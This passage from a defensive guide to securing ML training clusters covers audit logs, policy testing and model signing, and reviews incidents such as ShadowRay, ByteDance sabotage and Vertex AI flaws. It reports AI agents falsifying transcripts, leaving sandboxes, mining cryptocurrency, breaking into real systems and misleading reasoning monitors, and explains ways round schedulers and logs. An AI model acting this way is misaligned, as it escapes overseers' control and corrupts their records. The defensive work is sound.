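Suppose Carla approves an unusual job on Monday and it starts on Wednesday. If her approval refers to the script by its filename, train.py, anyone who can edit the file can change what runs. Her approval should instead refer to the hash of the code, and the policy service should fetch that exact version and make it read-only for the job. The same applies to libraries, because a script that installs "the latest version" of a package when it starts could run code that did not exist on Monday.

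Container images have a similar weakness. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as medical:stable, and whoever controls the image store can move the tag to a different image. A digest, which is a hash of the image, always refers to the same contents. KodeKloud, a training company, teaches administrators to enforce rules on image tags with an admission policy. For training jobs, the laboratory could go further and reject every image identified only by a tag. Ana can still type the tag, as long as the policy service replaces it with the digest before anyone approves the job.

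Approved code can also do something new with different settings. The configuration file for Ana's script sets both the starting model and the learning rate, but her template lets her change only the learning rate. The policy service should assemble the final configuration, including environment variables, and store its hash with the approval. When the job starts, the service has to compare that hash with the hash of the configuration the job will actually use. A check at submission is not enough, especially since Slurm skips it when a job restarts. The comparison could go in an administrator's script, which Slurm can run on each machine before a job begins.

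If Ben can log in to a GPU machine directly, he can start training without submitting a job to the scheduler, so no quota or data check applies. Slurm clusters can reject logins from users who have no job on that machine. Even then, a user who opens a shell inside an approved job can run any command with the job's credentials. The laboratory could allow shells in jobs on made-up data and forbid them in jobs on M. On SageMaker, remote debugging provides such a shell, and administrators can set a condition on its use.

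A less obvious route in Kubernetes is the nodes/proxy permission, which lets its holder run commands in every pod on a machine, bypassing both admission control and the audit log. The Kubernetes project warns that the "get" form of the permission, which looks read-only, is enough. Dmitri might well give it to a monitoring tool without realising that it lets the tool run commands.

Notebooks are harder to fit into the approval process because a researcher writes and runs code a few lines at a time, so there is no finished script to approve. The laboratory can still approve the conditions under which the code runs. A notebook that can read M should have no route out of the cluster, should write only to the medical team's folder, and should close after, say, eight hours. Everything it saves should carry M's label. An example policy from AWS requires notebooks to have no direct internet access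 and no root access. It also blocks later updates that would restore root access, a restriction that is easy to forget.

A job can also contain a second scheduler. Suppose Ana reserves 64 GPUs for three days and starts Ray inside her job to divide the work. If Ben can reach Ray's unprotected job service, he can submit his own training code, which will run with Ana's credentials and can read M. Slurm or Kubernetes will record only one long job by Ana. Even without Ben, Ana could run 50 different experiments through Ray, and the cluster's policy would have checked only her original job request.

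The firewall should therefore block connections to the inner scheduler from outside the job, and the inner scheduler should accept tasks only from the person who started it. All its tasks should share one data label. A permanent inner scheduler shared by several people has to send each task to the policy service, as the outer scheduler does. That delays every task, so many teams will probably prefer to start a separate inner scheduler for each job.

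### When the policy service is down

If the policy service crashes, the cluster can either refuse new jobs or admit them without a check. Kubernetes administrators make this choice with a setting called failurePolicy. Kubernetes' *validating admission policy v1* defines two values, Fail (the default) and Ignore. If an error prevents the cluster from evaluating a policy, Fail rejects the request and Ignore skips the policy. The setting affects only errors, so Ignore doesn't let through a job that breaks a working rule.

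Refusing new jobs while the policy service is down would delay few of them. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which would delay roughly 146 of the about 146,000 jobs the laboratory receives annually if they arrived evenly. Jobs already running could continue until their credentials expired. Refusal would also prevent anyone from getting a job on M past the checks by crashing the policy service, which may be much easier than breaking into it.

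If the policy service runs on the cluster, refusing requests while it is down can prevent it from restarting. Kubernetes tries to start a new copy after a crash, but the admission check rejects the copy because no policy service is available to approve it. The service therefore needs its own namespace, exempt from the check, where only a few administrators can create anything. Kubernetes similarly exempts admission policies from admission policy checks because, according to the project, a bad rule could otherwise prevent anyone from repairing it. Ordinary role permissions therefore have to protect those policies.

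According to SchedMD, if someone breaks or deletes the script for Slurm's job-submit plugin while the controller is running, the controller keeps using the last version that worked. This is safer than admitting every job, but a new restriction may not take effect, and nobody may notice. If the script is still invalid when the controller next restarts, the controller will not start, so a typing mistake could stop the whole scheduler months later. Administrators should test each new version on a spare controller, then submit a job that the new rule should reject.

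For most laboratories, it seems best to refuse jobs by default during an outage, with a narrow exception for low-risk work. Each day, the policy service could sign a list of templates that use only W and basic models, along with the people who may run them. During an outage, the scheduler would accept jobs that match the most recent list, up to a fixed number of GPU-hours, and give them credentials that cannot open M or C. Someone who lost their role that morning might still start a job on public text, but that risk is small. Jobs on patient records would have to wait until the outage ended.

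Operators will still face pressure to switch the checks off, particularly if an outage lasts through the night before a deadline. An emergency override should require two people, list the jobs it covers, and expire after a few hours. Without one, an operator might turn all the checks off and forget to turn them back on.

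## Recording jobs and testing the policy

The laboratory needs an audit log, which is a protected record of what people requested, what the policy service decided and what happened afterwards. If two people switch off the checks overnight, staff can use the log the next day to find out which jobs started unchecked. Months later, an auditor may use it to determine whether the cluster followed the written policy.

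### The record of one job

The policy service already has most of the facts when it makes its decision, so it can write the record itself. For Ana's usual overnight job, the record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job number | 48213 |
| Submitter | Ana, staff number 1047, acting for herself |
| Job identity | med-train, the project account for work on M |
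| Decisions | Accepted at 23:00; accepted again at the start, 02:20 |
| Approval | Template 12, version 3, approved by Carla |
| Policy version | 57 |
| Code | Script a41f, container image 7c09, configuration e2b8 |
| Data | M, September version, 5d3e |
| Starting model | General language model, 90ab |
| Purpose and output label | Medical research; restricted, patients |
| Compute granted | 64 GPUs for ten hours, or 640 GPU-hours |
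| Compute used | 634 GPU-hours, no restarts |
| Destination | Medical team's folder; five checkpoints, each with its hash |
| Refusals | Firewall blocked one outside connection at 02:23 |
| Exceptions | None |

The service records these facts as they happen, so a job's record consists of several entries with the same job number. Nobody has to edit the first entry to add the GPU-hours.

The policy version matters because rules change. If the laboratory tightens the rules on M in October, a job that was allowed in September could look like a violation. With the version number, an auditor can run the old rules on the recorded request and see whether they give the same decision. The laboratory therefore has to keep its old policies and scripts too, because it can't recreate a file from its hash.

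Refused requests also need entries. When the service refuses Ben's request to train on C, no job runs, and the scheduler may keep no trace of the request. A single refused request is probably a mistake, but forty in an evening, each naming a slightly different folder, suggest that a person or an agent is looking for a gap. The entry for an exception should name the waived rule, the substitute safeguard, the person who agreed to the exception and the time it ends.

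### Combining the cluster's logs

The policy service records requests and decisions, while other systems record what the jobs did. Each of them covers only part of the story.

| Log | A question it can settle alone | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounting | How many GPU-hours did med-train reserve last night? | Did the job read M? |
| Cluster interface log | Who created, changed or deleted this Kubernetes job? | What did the code do once it was running? |
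| Storage log | Which account opened M, and when? | Which person was behind a shared account? |
| Network log | How much did machine 41 send, and to what address? | Which job sent it? |

Suppose someone opens the firewall by mistake, and the network log shows machine 41 sending one gigabyte to an unknown address at 3:14. The scheduler's log shows that job 48390 had that machine from 2:00 until noon. The storage log shows that the job's account read all of M, which is about one gigabyte, at 2:05, and the policy service's log shows that Ana's agent submitted the job on her behalf. Together the four logs are strong evidence that the agent's job sent the patient records out, although the connection was probably encrypted, so none of them can show what was sent.

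This works only if times and machine identities are consistent across the logs. If the network log's clock is wrong by several hours, the investigators will blame whichever job was using the machine at the incorrectly logged time. If two jobs share a machine, its address doesn't distinguish them. The cluster should therefore synchronise its clocks and attach the job number to as many log entries as it can. Dmitri also has to check that the logs exist. On a self-managed cluster, Kubernetes writes the interface log only after an administrator configures it, and many storage systems don't record reads by default because reads are so frequent.

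### Protecting the log

Dmitri could misuse his rights on the cluster and then delete the evidence, so somebody outside his team should run the log. The log is append-only, which means his machines can add entries but can't change or remove them. Some cloud providers offer append-only storage with a lock that even the customer's own administrators can't lift before a set date.

A system outside a job's environment should write the log entries for that job. The OpenAI agents that falsified parts of their transcripts had access to those transcripts, and a training script that writes its own log could likewise falsify it.

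A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined. Suppose the log has 12,000 entries and Dmitri edits entry 500. Its hash no longer matches, and if he corrects that hash, the next one stops matching. To hide the edit, he would have to recalculate 11,501 hashes, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. The chain is therefore useful only if someone else has a copy of a recent hash. If the log service sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, Dmitri can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without the auditor being able to detect it.

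The auditor can use that copy to detect whether anyone has changed, removed, inserted or moved an entry. The laboratory still needs a backup because the chain can't be used to restore missing text. The chain also can't be used to detect an entry that was false when it was recorded.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a 2026 literature review, describes a more elaborate version that combines the hashes of data, code, settings and weights into one root hash and stores it on a distributed ledger, a database that many parties keep jointly. For a laboratory with one cluster, the hourly message to an auditor would probably serve the same purpose and be much simpler. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends adding the dataset's hash to an append-only log before training begins. That would prevent Ana from choosing afterwards which version of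 M to say she had used.

A hash chain can't reveal events that were never logged, so it can pass every check even when the log is incomplete. Anthropic had a logging failure of this kind on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the logging of flagged messages. About 50,000 people had access during that period.

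Anthropic could reconstruct the period only because it still had the raw transcripts. It used a model to search every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. After Anthropic set aside its own teams' work and deliberate safety tests, 62 remained. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The laboratory can look for missing entries by checking that every job in the scheduler's accounts has a decision in the audit log and that every credential for M has a job. It could also submit a harmless forbidden request once an hour and raise an alarm if the refusal doesn't appear in the log. A setting that turns off a check should never also turn off the record of it.

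### Signing a finished model

The audit log stays inside the laboratory, so when one of the hospitals receives Ana's model, it needs another way to check where the file came from. A digital signature provides one. The laboratory signs a statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that statement.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, distinguishes claims about integrity, provenance and other properties. For Ana's model, an integrity claim would give the file's hash. A provenance claim would add that the file came from job 48213, with M and the general language model as inputs. A property claim might be that an attack recovered none of 10,000 records. The signature shows who made each claim, but the hospital still has to decide whether to trust them.

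CoSAI advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could replace a model between the end of training and its publication. The laboratory should sign each checkpoint when the job ends, and again at promotion. It signs a list of the file hashes, like the one it makes for a dataset. Ana's script must not be able to use the signing key, or it could sign any claim about its own output.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that fits this design. An engineer submits the model, data and settings to a training platform, which returns the trained model with a signed bill of materials listing what went into it. Anyone who has the files can compare their hashes with the list. The prototype signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole that key could forge records for every model. *Sentry* (2025) builds on Sigstore, a signing system that ties each signature to a person's or program's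 login and records it in a log that others can check. Sigstore's keys last only a short time, so stealing one is less useful. Competitors could learn from a public log when the laboratory finishes a model, which is a reason to run a private copy of Sigstore.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the common bill-of-materials formats list an artifact's contents but not the session that changed it or whether a person reviewed the change. The signed claim should therefore include the job number, so that an auditor can use it to find the approval.

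Adoption of integrity checks is further along than adoption of provenance records. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free library that can sign models of any size and format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. But in September 2025 CoSAI still listed signed provenance among the library's future features. A valid signature on a downloaded model may therefore show who published it but not what data it was trained on.

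The laboratory should have its software sign every model, because researchers probably won't remember to do it. When signing is voluntary, most changes to ordinary code go unsigned. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits, which are recorded changes to code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 33% of commits in a much smaller sample from popular projects, but many of these came from bots or from GitHub's website, which signs automatically. Among changes that people pushed themselves, 9.65% were correctly signed.

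### Comparing booked and measured GPU-hours

A job started outside the scheduler has no entry in the audit log or the accounts, but it still uses a GPU. The laboratory can find such jobs by comparing the scheduler's accounts with readings from meters on the hardware.

Suppose the scheduler books 150,000 GPU-hours on the medical team's 256 GPUs in 30 days, and the meters show 163,000 hours of activity. The difference is 13,000 GPU-hours. A month of 30 days has 720 hours, so:

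13,000 / 720 ≈ 18 GPUs running all month

Most of this may be innocent. Dmitri checks the likely causes and finds that the accounting report counted only the last attempt of each restarted job, which explains 5,200 hours. His own hardware tests explain 3,100, and jobs that ran across the end of the month explain 1,400. He sorts the remaining 3,300 hours by machine and finds that almost all come from one machine, whose eight GPUs were busy for about 17 days while it had no job. The cause might be a process that kept running after its job ended, or someone who logged in directly and started training.

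The true gap may also be larger than 13,000 hours, because the booked hours include time when jobs left their GPUs idle. If the booked jobs kept their GPUs busy 90% of the time, they account for only 135,000 of the measured hours. The other 28,000 would equal 39 GPUs running all month. Monthly totals can hide unbooked work, because idle time in Ana's job offsets unbooked work on another machine. Dmitri should compare the booked and measured use of each GPU hour by hour and look for activity when no job was booked on it.

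A tolerance for small differences also needs care, because one percent of the cluster's monthly capacity is 7,373 GPU-hours, enough for eleven jobs of the size Ana usually runs. Anyone with full control of a machine may also be able to falsify the meter that runs on it. Power readings from outside the machine are harder to fake. Eighteen H100s at their full 700 watts each draw about 12.6 kilowatts, which should be visible on the electricity supply.

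### Anthropic's search of its old records

Records help only if someone reads them, as Anthropic found in July 2026. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking evaluations. The evaluations tested finished or nearly finished models and were not training jobs, but they left the same kind of records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs. Six of them led to three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside partner had left the connection open. In the incident with the most serious impact, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

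The review began on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been available for about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, some time after the runs. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a reviewer had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

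1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

With a 10% sample, it would have been about 47%. Searching the network logs for outside addresses could have covered every run with much less work, since these runs were supposed to have no internet access.

The July review was incomplete. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

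Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to a model for closer reading. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic also tested newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on the three incidents from the July review. The monitors missed one incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that everything was a simulation. Reviewers of the laboratory's records should therefore start with connections and file accesses, and check an agent's explanation against them.

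### Submitting forbidden jobs on purpose

Reviewing old records finds failures after they happen, but the laboratory can find some earlier by trying to break its own rules. Google Cloud's Slurm tutorial includes a small test of this kind. The user limits a team to six machines, then submits a job that needs seven. The job waits in the queue with a code that identifies the limit. If the user forgets to cancel the test job, it could start when the limit is removed later in the tutorial.

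The tests should cover the whole policy and use made-up records that carry M's or C's label, so that a failure does no harm.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Ana trains on M and names the open folder | Refuse |
| Ana trains on M, starting from the nightly model | Refuse, because no permitted purpose remains |
| Ben submits a job the day after his internship ends | Refuse at login |
| Ana submits a job on W whose script opens M | Start the job, but deny the read |
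| Ana edits a queued job to add ten hours | Treat it as a new request |
| A job restarts after Carla withdraws its template | Refuse at the restart |
| Ana submits her usual job | Run it |

The last test is necessary because a policy service that refused everything would pass most of the others. For each test, someone should also check that the log contains the decision and the right reason. If a job fails because Ana mistyped a folder name, the test doesn't show whether the data rule works.

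The laboratory should repeat the tests after every change to the policy, the scheduler or the storage, and perhaps every night. The test for expired accounts should cover Ben's keys, queued jobs and agents as well as his login.

### How much 300 refusals prove

If the laboratory submits 300 forbidden requests, chosen at random, and the service refuses them all, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of forbidden requests get through. If a fraction p gets through, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 refusals without a failure.

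The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. If one forbidden request in 1,000 gets through, 300 random tests have a 74% chance of missing the flaw. But an attacker who finds it, perhaps by noticing that interactive jobs skip a check, can use it every time. An AI agent could try thousands of variations in an afternoon. Repeated refusals should therefore trigger an alert, which would also give the attacker a reason to go slowly.

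For the basic rules, testing every case is better than random sampling. The laboratory has six roles, seven possible combinations of its three datasets, and six kinds of destination, which makes 252 cases, fewer than the 300 random requests. Including the three ways to submit a job raises the total to 756. Random requests are more useful for details that have too many possibilities to list, such as file paths and settings. To test deliberate attacks, the laboratory needs people or agents who try to get around the rules, as OpenAI's agents did during its September pause. If the attackers had only an afternoon, their failure to break in is weak evidence that the policy is secure.

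### Reviewing who has access

Tests show how the service applies its permissions, but those permissions may be wrong. Expiry dates remove forgotten grants, and a periodic access review can find access that nobody meant to give. Every three months, the laboratory could list all the accounts that can open M by any route, including groups, service accounts, backups and administrators' rights, and compare the list with the approved roles and current staff.

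If Carla expects 11 accounts and the list has 14, she should ask about the other three before she renews anything. One may belong to a monitoring tool that received broad rights during an outage. The review should show when each account last used its access, because an account that hasn't opened M for six months probably doesn't need that access.

Here too, reviewers can get into the habit of approving everything. The laboratory could test for this by adding five made-up accounts to a copy of the list. If Carla approves two of them, the review is less reliable than the signed lists make it look.

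### Privacy of staff and of the logs

The audit log shows when Ana works, what she tries to run, and how often she makes mistakes. Under EU data protection law, such entries are personal data, and in Germany a works council usually has a say before an employer introduces a system that can monitor staff. The laboratory should tell people what it records and why, and should not use the log to judge their productivity. If researchers think that every failed job counts against them, some will share accounts or run tests outside the scheduler, which will make the records less reliable.

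The logs are also useful to an attacker because they list project names, file locations, approvers and the requests that got through. A debug log may contain a patient record. An attacker can recover a short value, such as a patient number, from its hash by hashing every possible value and looking for a match, though this doesn't work on the hash of a whole dataset.

Few people should therefore be able to read the full log, and the system should record each search of it. Carla could see the jobs on M without seeing the rest of Ana's activity. Investigating a particular person should require approval from someone outside that person's team.

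Append-only storage makes it harder for the laboratory to delete personal data when the law requires it. The laboratory can put a random number in the log in place of Ana's name and keep the link between them in a separate file. It can then delete the link without breaking the hash chain, although her pattern of work might still identify her.

The laboratory must also decide how long to keep each log. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it couldn't have found its January incident in August. A year seems a reasonable minimum for storage and network logs, if the laboratory has the space. Lineage entries should last as long as the model or any model made from it, because a hospital may withdraw its data years after Ana has left.

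## What goes wrong on clusters without these controls

Organisations seldom publish accounts of failures on their own training clusters. Most public information comes from security companies, which have products to sell, from a lawsuit, and from a few paragraphs in a paper on another subject. But four cases are documented well enough to show which control was missing and how someone could detect the problem.

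### Strangers submitting jobs

Before Ray added its token check in late 2025, its developers relied on operators to keep it on a closed network, and many operators didn't. Starting in late 2023, attackers found Ray clusters that were open to the internet and submitted jobs to them. The security company Oligo disclosed the attacks in March 2024 and named the campaign ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers. Oligo discovered it in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024.

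The attackers mostly used Ray's ordinary features. Their first job reported back, which confirmed that the cluster would run their code. A later job counted the processors and GPUs and requested about 60% of them. Ray's scheduler could start a copy on every machine. When a job failed, they read the error message in Ray's job history and sent a corrected version. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, attack websites and look for more open clusters.

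The attackers' jobs could read much of what the clusters' legitimate jobs could read. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the attackers took database passwords. They could also access models, source code and user data, although the researchers don't show that anyone copied them. One server was connected to storage that held 240 gigabytes of compressed code, models and datasets. Another compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

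If attackers took 60% of the fictional laboratory's GPUs for a weekend, they would use about 29,500 GPU-hours, worth $116,000 at the cloud price the laboratory uses for its budgets. If their jobs could also open M, that would be a bigger problem than the lost compute.

Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo put the number of exposed servers at over 200,000 in one place and more than 230,000 in another, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They call this a tenfold increase, but growth from a few thousand to 200,000 would be much larger. Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised and gave no figure, so the number of real victims could be far below 200,000.

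An operator who watched only Ray's dashboard could easily have missed the mining. In one case, a hidden program was using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while the dashboard showed 0% GPU utilisation. The attackers also gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes and sent their traffic through the port that encrypted websites use. But Ray's job history listed jobs that nobody in the organisation had submitted, and comparing booked and measured GPU-hours would probably have exposed the rest.

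The first repair is to block outside access to the port, which may take only minutes but doesn't remove attackers who are already inside. In the second campaign, infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes, and the attackers had added their own login keys. Operators therefore have to rebuild the machines from clean images and replace every password and key that a job could have read. Closing the attackers' accounts helped only briefly. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed their code on 5 November, and by 10 November they were using GitHub instead. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

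Ray's maintainers dispute that the open job service is a vulnerability. They consider Ray safe in a trusted environment and advise that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." They saw nothing to fix, so no version of Ray counted as fixed. An operator who installed every update could still be exposed, and tools that look for outdated software could not detect the problem. The maintainers are right that a cluster needs a firewall, but some operators will always miss a warning in the documentation, so a safer default would have prevented a lot of harm.

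Saglam (2025) announced the token check for Anyscale, which develops Ray, in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. When the check is on, every request must include a secret piece of text called a token. Saglam describes the check as "opt-out" at first and expects it to become the default in future releases. But Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026, so upgrading to version 2.52 or later doesn't close an open cluster unless the operator also turns the check on.

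All users of a cluster share one token, so Ray can't tell Ana from Ben. To shut Ben out when his internship ends, Dmitri would have to replace the token for everybody. The token keeps strangers out, but the laboratory still needs its policy service to apply roles and record who asked for what.

A closed network also doesn't protect against attacks through a browser inside it. Ray 2.52.0 fixed a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a malicious web page use a developer's Firefox or Safari browser to run code through their local copy of Ray. Researchers who test Ray scripts on their laptops therefore need the upgrade too.

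### An insider who could reach colleagues' jobs

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of attacking a research project's training jobs. A login check would not have helped, because he had a valid account. According to the company's internal notice of 5 November 2024, as summarised in ifeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), he was unhappy with how his team shared out resources, and in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the jobs. ByteDance dismissed him in August.

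The company then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode (2024) reports that the company claimed he had disrupted a research project but had not affected official projects or other business.

Much larger figures had already spread online, in rumours of damage to a run on 8,000 GPUs and losses of more than ten million dollars. The headline of Rogelberg's Fortune article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024), stated the $10 million loss as fact. According to Yang's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026), ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated. In court, it sought damages of about a ninth of the rumoured loss.

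The former intern, Tian Keyu, gave his account on a podcast in October 2026. He admitted interfering with a colleague's jobs but denied "poisoning" anything. He said that another intern had been taking people's GPUs and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. So he had GPT write a program that stopped or stalled the other intern's jobs, and he used it about five times over roughly ten days.

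Former colleagues published a much more serious account the same day. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) names three witnesses who vouch for it, while Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) counts five. The colleagues allege that the tampering began in March 2024, three months before the period in ByteDance's notice. They say it started with LlamaGen, an image project that used fewer than 100 GPUs, and moved to Goku, a large video project, when the company gave Goku more hardware. These allegations come from one side, and Tian had not responded to them by mid-October.

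The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, about 6% of what ByteDance had asked for. It rejected the 8-million-yuan damages claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026. It is unclear whether Tian also lost his wages. UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* lists them separately from the 500,000 yuan, but Tian said on the podcast that the sum equaled his wages plus legal costs.

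In all three accounts, an intern could interfere with training jobs that weren't his. A laboratory can fix that weakness without knowing which account is right about the dates or the motive.

If the colleagues' account is accurate, it also shows why sabotage can go unnoticed for months. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which retells it, describes video training runs that failed every two or three days at first and later every few hours. In a job on about a hundred machines, one would produce wildly wrong values, then behave normally when engineers tested it alone. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked on the problem in shifts around the clock. Some of the alleged changes left their monitoring figures looking normal. The colleagues also say that Tian took part in the daily debugging meetings, where he could have learned what the team planned to check next.

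They say the discovery came on 30 July, when someone examined the software on a machine that kept failing and found that part of a standard library had changed. The login records showed that only one person besides the machine's owners had logged in, and they identify him as Tian.

The laboratory can check both of these clues automatically. Ana's usual job runs on eight machines, and the policy service already has the hash of the approved image. Comparing the software on all eight with that image would take minutes, so it makes sense to do it before anyone spends a week adjusting the learning rate. The laboratory could also list everyone who logs in to a machine during somebody else's job. Most entries will be administrators doing repairs, and the rest should be few enough to ask about.

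When a comparison finds an altered file, the operators should save a copy as evidence, stop the job, and rebuild the machines from the approved image. They then have to decide which checkpoint to trust. If nobody knows when the tampering began, every checkpoint from the period is suspect. Two months of suspect work at the medical team's full share comes to 368,640 GPU-hours, or about $1.45 million, though most of it would probably turn out to be sound.

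Preventing a repeat requires access controls between individual colleagues as well as between teams. Ben should be able to cancel only his own jobs. Shared files that a job depends on should be read-only and have a recorded hash. In the colleagues' account, somebody had added noise to the image project's training files on shared storage, and the project recovered only after its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy and locked the permissions.

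ByteDance's notice says that Tian was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and Tian says that another intern was taking people's GPUs. Per-person limits within the team might have prevented some of this resentment. If Ben thinks a colleague is taking more than a fair share, the scheduler's records can show whether he is right, and the head of his team should have to answer the complaint.

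### A job with more rights than its submitter

Tian's alleged reach depended on access to other people's machines and files. A user of Google's Vertex AI, a service for training and running models, could gain similar reach just by submitting a training job. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published this finding in November 2024, according to The Hacker News (2024).

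A custom training job on Vertex AI runs the customer's own code. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* explains that Google ran these jobs under a service agent, an account that acts for the service inside the customer's project (Google's unit for grouping data, machines and permissions). By default, the agent could read, write, create and delete all of the project's storage buckets and read every table in BigQuery, Google's database for large datasets. With only the permission to create custom jobs, the researchers ran code that obtained the agent's credentials and used them to open data that their own account could not.

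This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the service agent in place of the training portal's shared account. An administrator who reviewed the submitter's permissions would have found nothing wrong, because the excess rights belonged to the service agent.

A second flaw affected permission to deploy models. The researchers deployed a model with hidden code in their test project. The code ran under a read-only account but could still copy every other model deployed in the project. These included the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which Google's own console did not let customers export. An attacker could have published such a model and waited for someone to download and deploy it. Unit 42 tested both flaws in its own environment and reports no attack on a real customer.

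Attacks like these would be hard to spot in the storage log because it would show only a service agent opening a bucket, which is routine. The laboratory can look for accounts that open data that no current job requested. For example, if the log shows the agent reading M at 3:00 when the only jobs running under it requested W, someone should investigate.

Unit 42 says Google has fixed both flaws but doesn't explain how. A customer can test the fix by putting made-up data in a bucket and having someone who cannot open that bucket submit a job that tries to read it. A more lasting fix is to replace the default service agent with an account of the customer's own that has only the permissions it needs. Google now recommends this, according to the security blog Security Point Break (2026). The recommendation came after Unit 42, in later research, turned an AI agent on Vertex AI against the customer's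 cloud environment. Keeping M and C in separate projects would also limit the damage if another default account has too many permissions.

In 2026, Unit 42 found a related weakness in how Google's software library chose where to upload models. When a user uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, the library built a bucket name from the project's identifier and region. An attacker who knew the identifier could create a bucket with that name first, and the library would upload the model there without warning. The attacker could then quickly replace the model with one containing malicious code, which would run when the victim deployed it.

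Google made the names unpredictable on 31 March 2026 and added a check on the bucket's owner on 15 April, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fix is in software that customers install, so an old copy in a notebook or an overnight pipeline can still be vulnerable. If the laboratory used this service, the product team would have to update the copy that the nightly account uses, which is easy to forget because nobody opens it. It should also specify a bucket that the laboratory owns in each request.

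### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In the last case, the unauthorised activity came from the model being trained. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an AI agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as repairing software, and ROME could run code while working on them.

An agent in training started steps that caused a burst of firewall violations on Alibaba Cloud. The traffic came from the training servers and included attempts to reach internal systems and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder. The alerts returned at irregular times across several runs, and the team traced them to the agent by comparing them with the training records and logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent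 was using tools and running code.

The agent diverted GPUs from training to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs. None of its tasks included instructions to mine or required it. In the case the team found most striking, the agent also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could have let someone control the server remotely. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections can't stop this, because the connection starts inside the network.

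The team doesn't report how many episodes there were, how many GPU-hours were lost or who owned the outside address. It attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but doesn't compare the model with the same model before that training. The sandbox software was designed to restrict each sandbox's network access, and the team doesn't explain how the traffic got out anyway. Still, the behaviour is easier to believe after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also left their sandboxes without anyone asking them to.

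The first warning did not come from the training curves, which researchers probably watch most closely. *Let It Flow* explains that in this kind of training, many GPUs are underused while a few long attempts finish. Mining on that spare capacity might not have delayed the run much, so it may also have been hard to notice that way.

To find the cause, the team had to match the firewall's alerts with the log of the agent's actions. This would be hard on many clusters. If the laboratory ran 2,000 sandboxes on 40 machines, an alert that identified only the machine would leave 50 possible sandboxes. If each sandbox had its own network address, the address in the alert would identify the right one.

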